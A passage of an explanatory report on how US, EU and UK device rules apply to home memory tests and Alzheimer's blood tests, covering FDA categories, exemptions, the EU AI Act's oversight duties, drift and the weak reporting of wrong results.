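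A wellness app may still suggest that the user see a health professional, as long as it does not name a condition or call the result abnormal. If Ruth got that message after a memory test, she would probably think of dementia anyway. She would have learned much the same thing as from a screening app, but the company would not have had to show how often the message is wrong. The FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products comply with device rules, and it warns that being covered by this policy is not evidence that a product works.

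Finger-prick kits cannot use this route, because the FDA does not treat products that pierce the skin as low risk.

A company might instead present its app as advice. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the conditions. The software must use ordinary medical information, not images or signals, and must support a professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the reasons for its advice, partly because people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions. Software that advises patients or caregivers is a device, though the FDA still applies its wellness policy to it.

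Speech tools that screen for dementia would probably count as medical devices even if only a doctor saw the result. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences to diagnose bronchitis, which looks very similar to analysing speech for signs of dementia.

The FDA has a separate category for software that estimates whether someone with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) will get worse within a set period. It created the category when it authorised a product called BrainSee. According to the Innolitics record, doctors may use such software only alongside other information.

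A home screening company would want to tell users to "check yourself for signs of dementia", but none of the three claims in the table quite matches this. That is screening, so the app cannot be a wellness product, and the category for assessment aids is prescription-only. No cognitive test appears to have US authorisation for home dementia screening without a prescription.

### The category created for Cognivue

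When the FDA authorised Cognivue in 2015, it created a new category, the "computerized cognitive assessment aid". *Computerized cognitive assessment aid*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), defines these as prescription devices that use scores on cognitive tasks to interpret a person's current level of cognitive function. They are not intended for diagnosis, either alone or alongside other tests.

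The category is Class II, the middle of three US risk classes. Makers must document and test their software, analyse its hazards and give hardware specifications. The label must carry a warning that the device does not identify clinical diagnoses and is not a stand-alone diagnostic. It must also include a summary of any testing. If available, the summary must give sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and how the maker chose the cut-offs, so a maker that has never measured sensitivity does not have to report it.

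Makers of Class II devices usually have to send the FDA a premarket notification, also called a 510(k), which argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Most cognitive assessment aids are exempt. The exception covers a device that meets both of these conditions:

- it is intended for "diagnostic assessment of specific diseases or conditions"; and
- its inputs are "visual cues, auditory cues, and/or functional use of the hand".

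Almost every memory test meets the second condition, so in practice the exemption depends on the first. A company keeps the exemption if its test reports "cognitive function" but loses it if it claims the test assesses Alzheimer's disease. A test sold with that claim may not even fit the category, since the definition excludes diagnostic devices.

The FDA proposed the exemption from premarket notification in March 2017 and finalized it that July, according to its *Exemptions From Premarket Notification for Class I and Class II Devices* (2019). RegDataLab's *PKQ — Computerized Cognitive Assessment Aid Class II*, a copy of FDA data, lists three submissions in the original category, the latest from January 2017. Exempt products, which can be sold without clearance, have a separate code, PTY. Innolitics' *PTY · Computerized Cognitive Assessment Aid, Exempt* shows no cleared devices under that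 code, but AccessGUDID, the US device database, has entries there for BrainCheck's test (*DEVICE*, 2023) and Linus Health's Core Cognitive Evaluation (*DEVICE*, 2024).

BrainCheck advertises its product as an "FDA Class II" assessment in *FDA Class II Digital Cognitive Assessment*. The label accurately describes the product's level of risk and the rules that apply to it, but many readers will take it to mean that the FDA examined the test and found that it works. BrainCheck also tells clinicians never to interpret the score in isolation, which matches the category's limits.

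### What this assures once the test goes home

The rule was clearly written for clinics. The label must include any instructions that "technicians must convey to patients", but a person at home has no technician. Makers must specify the hardware, but home users take the test on whatever phone or laptop they own. The label must also state the intended environment, although the rule does not require a new accuracy study when that environment changes from a clinic to a home.

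Under the general conditions in the eCFR, even a maker covered by the exemption must notify the FDA if it intends a device for lay use when only health professionals have used that type of device before. A company would therefore have to notify the FDA before selling a cognitive assessment aid directly to Frank.

The rules are less clear when a doctor orders the test and the patient takes it alone at home. A maker can argue that the professional is still the user because the doctor receives and interprets the result, even though the patient operates the device. BrainCheck advertises testing "in clinic or remotely". If the professional does count as the user, a test can move into the home without the FDA reviewing how well it works there, and the only real check is the evidence on unsupervised testing described earlier.

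Innolitics reproduces an FDA statement that Cognivue's safety and effectiveness had not been established in people with less than 12 years of education. A clinician who has read this can choose another test for a patient who left school at 14, but an app store has no way to do this for its users. This limit applies only to Cognivue. The rule for the whole category requires other makers to say whom their test is for, but does not require them to study people with little schooling.

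### Blood tests

The FDA has been more restrictive with Alzheimer's blood tests, which make a more specific claim. In August 2026, it cleared PrecivityAD2 for people aged 40 and over whose doctors are already evaluating their symptoms. Practical Neurology's *FDA Clears PrecivityAD2 Blood Test to Aid Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports that health professionals experienced in evaluating cognitive impairment should order the test, and that the clearance does not cover population screening. In a study supplied by the company, which included 1,142 people with symptoms, amyloid scans or spinal fluid tests confirmed 93.1% of negative results.

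The FDA cleared a second test, Roche's Elecsys pTau217, within days. Psychiatric Times (2026) notes that it is not a stand-alone test either, and that nobody has established its safety and effectiveness for predicting dementia.

A company whose test measures amyloid pathology has to show that the test is accurate against a strong reference standard, and even then is not allowed to offer it for screening. A company whose test gives a memory score can often start selling to clinics without sending the FDA any accuracy data. The requirements differ because the companies make different claims about their tests, but this may surprise a patient, who could reasonably see both as dementia tests.

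According to AARP, blood tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, known as laboratory-developed tests, do not need federal approval. The maker of PrecivityAD2 sold an earlier version of its test this way. A mail-in kit may therefore rely on an analysis that the FDA has not reviewed.

### The European Union

The EU also starts from intended use, but it requires outside review more often. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is normally at least Class IIa. Before a Class IIa device can be certified, a notified body (an independent organisation that national authorities appoint) must assess the maker's quality system and a sample of its technical files. Medical Device Network reports that Linus Health obtained a Class IIa certificate for the Core Cognitive Evaluation, which is exempt from premarket notification in the United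 States.

The regulation also requires makers of devices for lay people to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that users will mishandle the device or misinterpret its results. For a home memory test, this is a good reason to test the wording of results on older people, as well as the accuracy of the score. A wellness app with no medical purpose falls outside the regulation, so in Europe too, makers can avoid these duties by wording their product descriptions carefully.

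Blood kits come under a separate regulation for laboratory tests. It defines self-testing to include testing services that companies offer to the public online, and it requires a notified body to assess most self-tests.

The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. A Class IIa speech agent would therefore qualify, but a word-list test scored by a fixed rule might not count as AI. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output.

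An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

Even then, human oversight will be hard to apply at home. The Act requires a hospital that uses a high-risk system to assign competent people to oversee it, but does not require this of someone who uses a system for personal purposes. If Frank buys a speech agent and takes the test alone, only he is in a position to oversee it. The developer could build in a clinician's review, and probably should for a dementia test, but a clinician who can override a result will not always recognise when it is wrong.

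### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical devices mainly under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows EU rules. Both treat software for diagnosing or monitoring disease as a medical device. But in Great Britain much of this software falls into Class I, the lowest class, so makers can declare that their own software complies without an independent assessment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has said it intends to put more software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts devices with EU certificates, so a test used there may have been assessed by a notified body or only by its maker.

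The UK National Screening Committee advises against population screening for dementia, but this does not prevent a company from selling a home test, because the committee advises on public programmes and the MHRA regulates products. The health service may have good reason not to offer everyone a test that is legal to sell.

### Updates and drift

A developer can change an app's scoring model, speech recogniser or the wording of its results overnight, and new wording alone can change which rules apply. National Law Review advises makers of wellness products to review notifications, dashboards and marketing together before every major update, because these can alter a product's intended use. If a wellness app began to describe a low score as a possible sign of dementia, it would become a medical device even though the test was identical.

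For products it reviews, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it may make and how it will test them. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission. These plans are optional. For example, VoxNeuro's EEG software for cognitive function received clearance in June 2026 after a review of almost nine months, and its record in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists no authorised plan. Makers of products exempt from review have no clearance to amend, so they mostly decide for themselves whether an update needs new accuracy data.

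Accuracy can also change even if the maker doesn't alter the app, which is called drift. New phones may respond to touch at a different speed, or the app may become popular with people who are older or less fluent in its language than those in the validation study.

Suppose that a new phone operating system makes everyone's responses slightly slower, which lowers scores by 0.3 standard deviations. The test starts with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, 10% of users are impaired, and scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. For every 1,000 users:

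| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired people flagged | 80 | 87 |
| Unimpaired people flagged | 135 | 208 |
| Positive result right | 37% | 29% |

The developer could notice that the app now flags 295 people instead of 215. But an influx of older users would also increase that number, and many of the extra positive results would then be correct. To find the cause, the developer would have to compare scores by phone model and software version, and arrange clinical assessments for a random sample of recent users. The developer would probably learn little from complaints alone, since most of the 73 additional people with false alarms would not know that their results were wrong.

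### One adverse event report

The FDA's total product life cycle (*TPLC*) database page for Cognivue's original product code showed one adverse event report, from 2025. The report listed problems with labelling, product quality and "smoking", which presumably means that some hardware gave off smoke. The patient had no symptoms. The page showed no reports of missed dementia or false alarms.

Readers can learn very little from this page about how often the tests cause harm. It covers code PKQ but not the exempt code PTY, so reports about BrainCheck's or Linus Health's tests would probably appear elsewhere. The FDA also does not enforce its reporting rules for low-risk wellness products. Nobody can calculate a rate from the page either, because it does not show how many people took the tests.

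The US reporting system is also poorly suited to capturing wrong results. Manufacturers must report when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. A test with a labeled specificity of 85% is performing as described when it wrongly flags 15% of unimpaired people, so those errors are not malfunctions.

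If 100,000 people took that test and 10% were impaired, it would miss 2,000 impaired people and give false alarms to 13,500 others (again assuming 80% sensitivity). All 15,500 errors could go unreported. A doctor who later diagnoses a missed case may never learn about the test. Someone with a false alarm may be relieved when a doctor clears them and see no reason to contact a regulator. Patients and individual doctors can report problems to the FDA, but they do not have to.

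Even reported malfunctions can be hard to count, because the FDA lets makers of these devices combine some of them into summary reports. The EU and Great Britain require makers to actively collect safety and performance data as well as report serious incidents. This makes wrong results easier to find, but a maker still has to learn which users were impaired. It could ask a random sample of users, with their consent, what a doctor later concluded, and offer an assessment to those who had not seen a doctor. Publishing the results by age, language and software version would let clinicians check whether the original accuracy figures still held.

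### How strict the rules should be

One argument for light rules is that they could widen access to screening. Many people with dementia have no diagnosis, specialists are scarce, and a memory test cannot injure anyone in the way a faulty implant can. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), which supports the FDA's work, held a public meeting in March on diagnostics sold without a prescription. In its summary, the foundation notes that home tests gave people answers faster during the Covid-19 pandemic, and warns that uncertainty about approval and payment can slow innovation. Expensive reviews could also favour large companies, and developers might be reluctant to fix problems if every correction needed new paperwork.

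The current US administration is sympathetic to this view. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the January guidance on decision support as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". However, the law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance kept many existing policies.

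The comparison with home Covid tests is limited because checking a dementia result can take months and require a specialist, and a wrong result may affect decisions for years. A laboratory could check a home Covid test within days, and a wrong result usually mattered for a week or two.

The main objection to light rules is that any harm from a memory test comes from the information it gives. Under its wellness policy, the FDA considers whether a product is invasive, implanted or uses a risky technology such as a laser. It acknowledges inaccuracy as a risk in one example, an exercise tracker, but considers the risk low when the maker makes no claim about disease. This is reasonable for counting steps but less so for a memory score, because many people who take a memory test are worried about dementia whether or not the app mentions it.

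Light rules can also reward companies that don't measure how accurate their tests are. A developer who pays for a study of home users and publishes a specificity of 82% may look worse than a competitor who promises "brain health insights" and has no accuracy data. Very strict rules could have a similar effect if they persuaded developers to drop the word "dementia" and sell their tests as wellness products. Stricter rules for medical claims would therefore work only if regulators also looked at what wellness apps lead users to believe.

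In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as conversational tools, including how to monitor them after release. It received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output would matter, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The American Medical Association (AMA) also wants oversight to depend on risk and to protect patients.

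A speech agent that tests Frank at home and explains his result, with no clinician involved, acts very independently. Its risk on the Chamber's second measure depends on whether regulators count a delayed diagnosis as a serious consequence. If they consider only the ten-minute test's direct effects on him, the software will look almost harmless.
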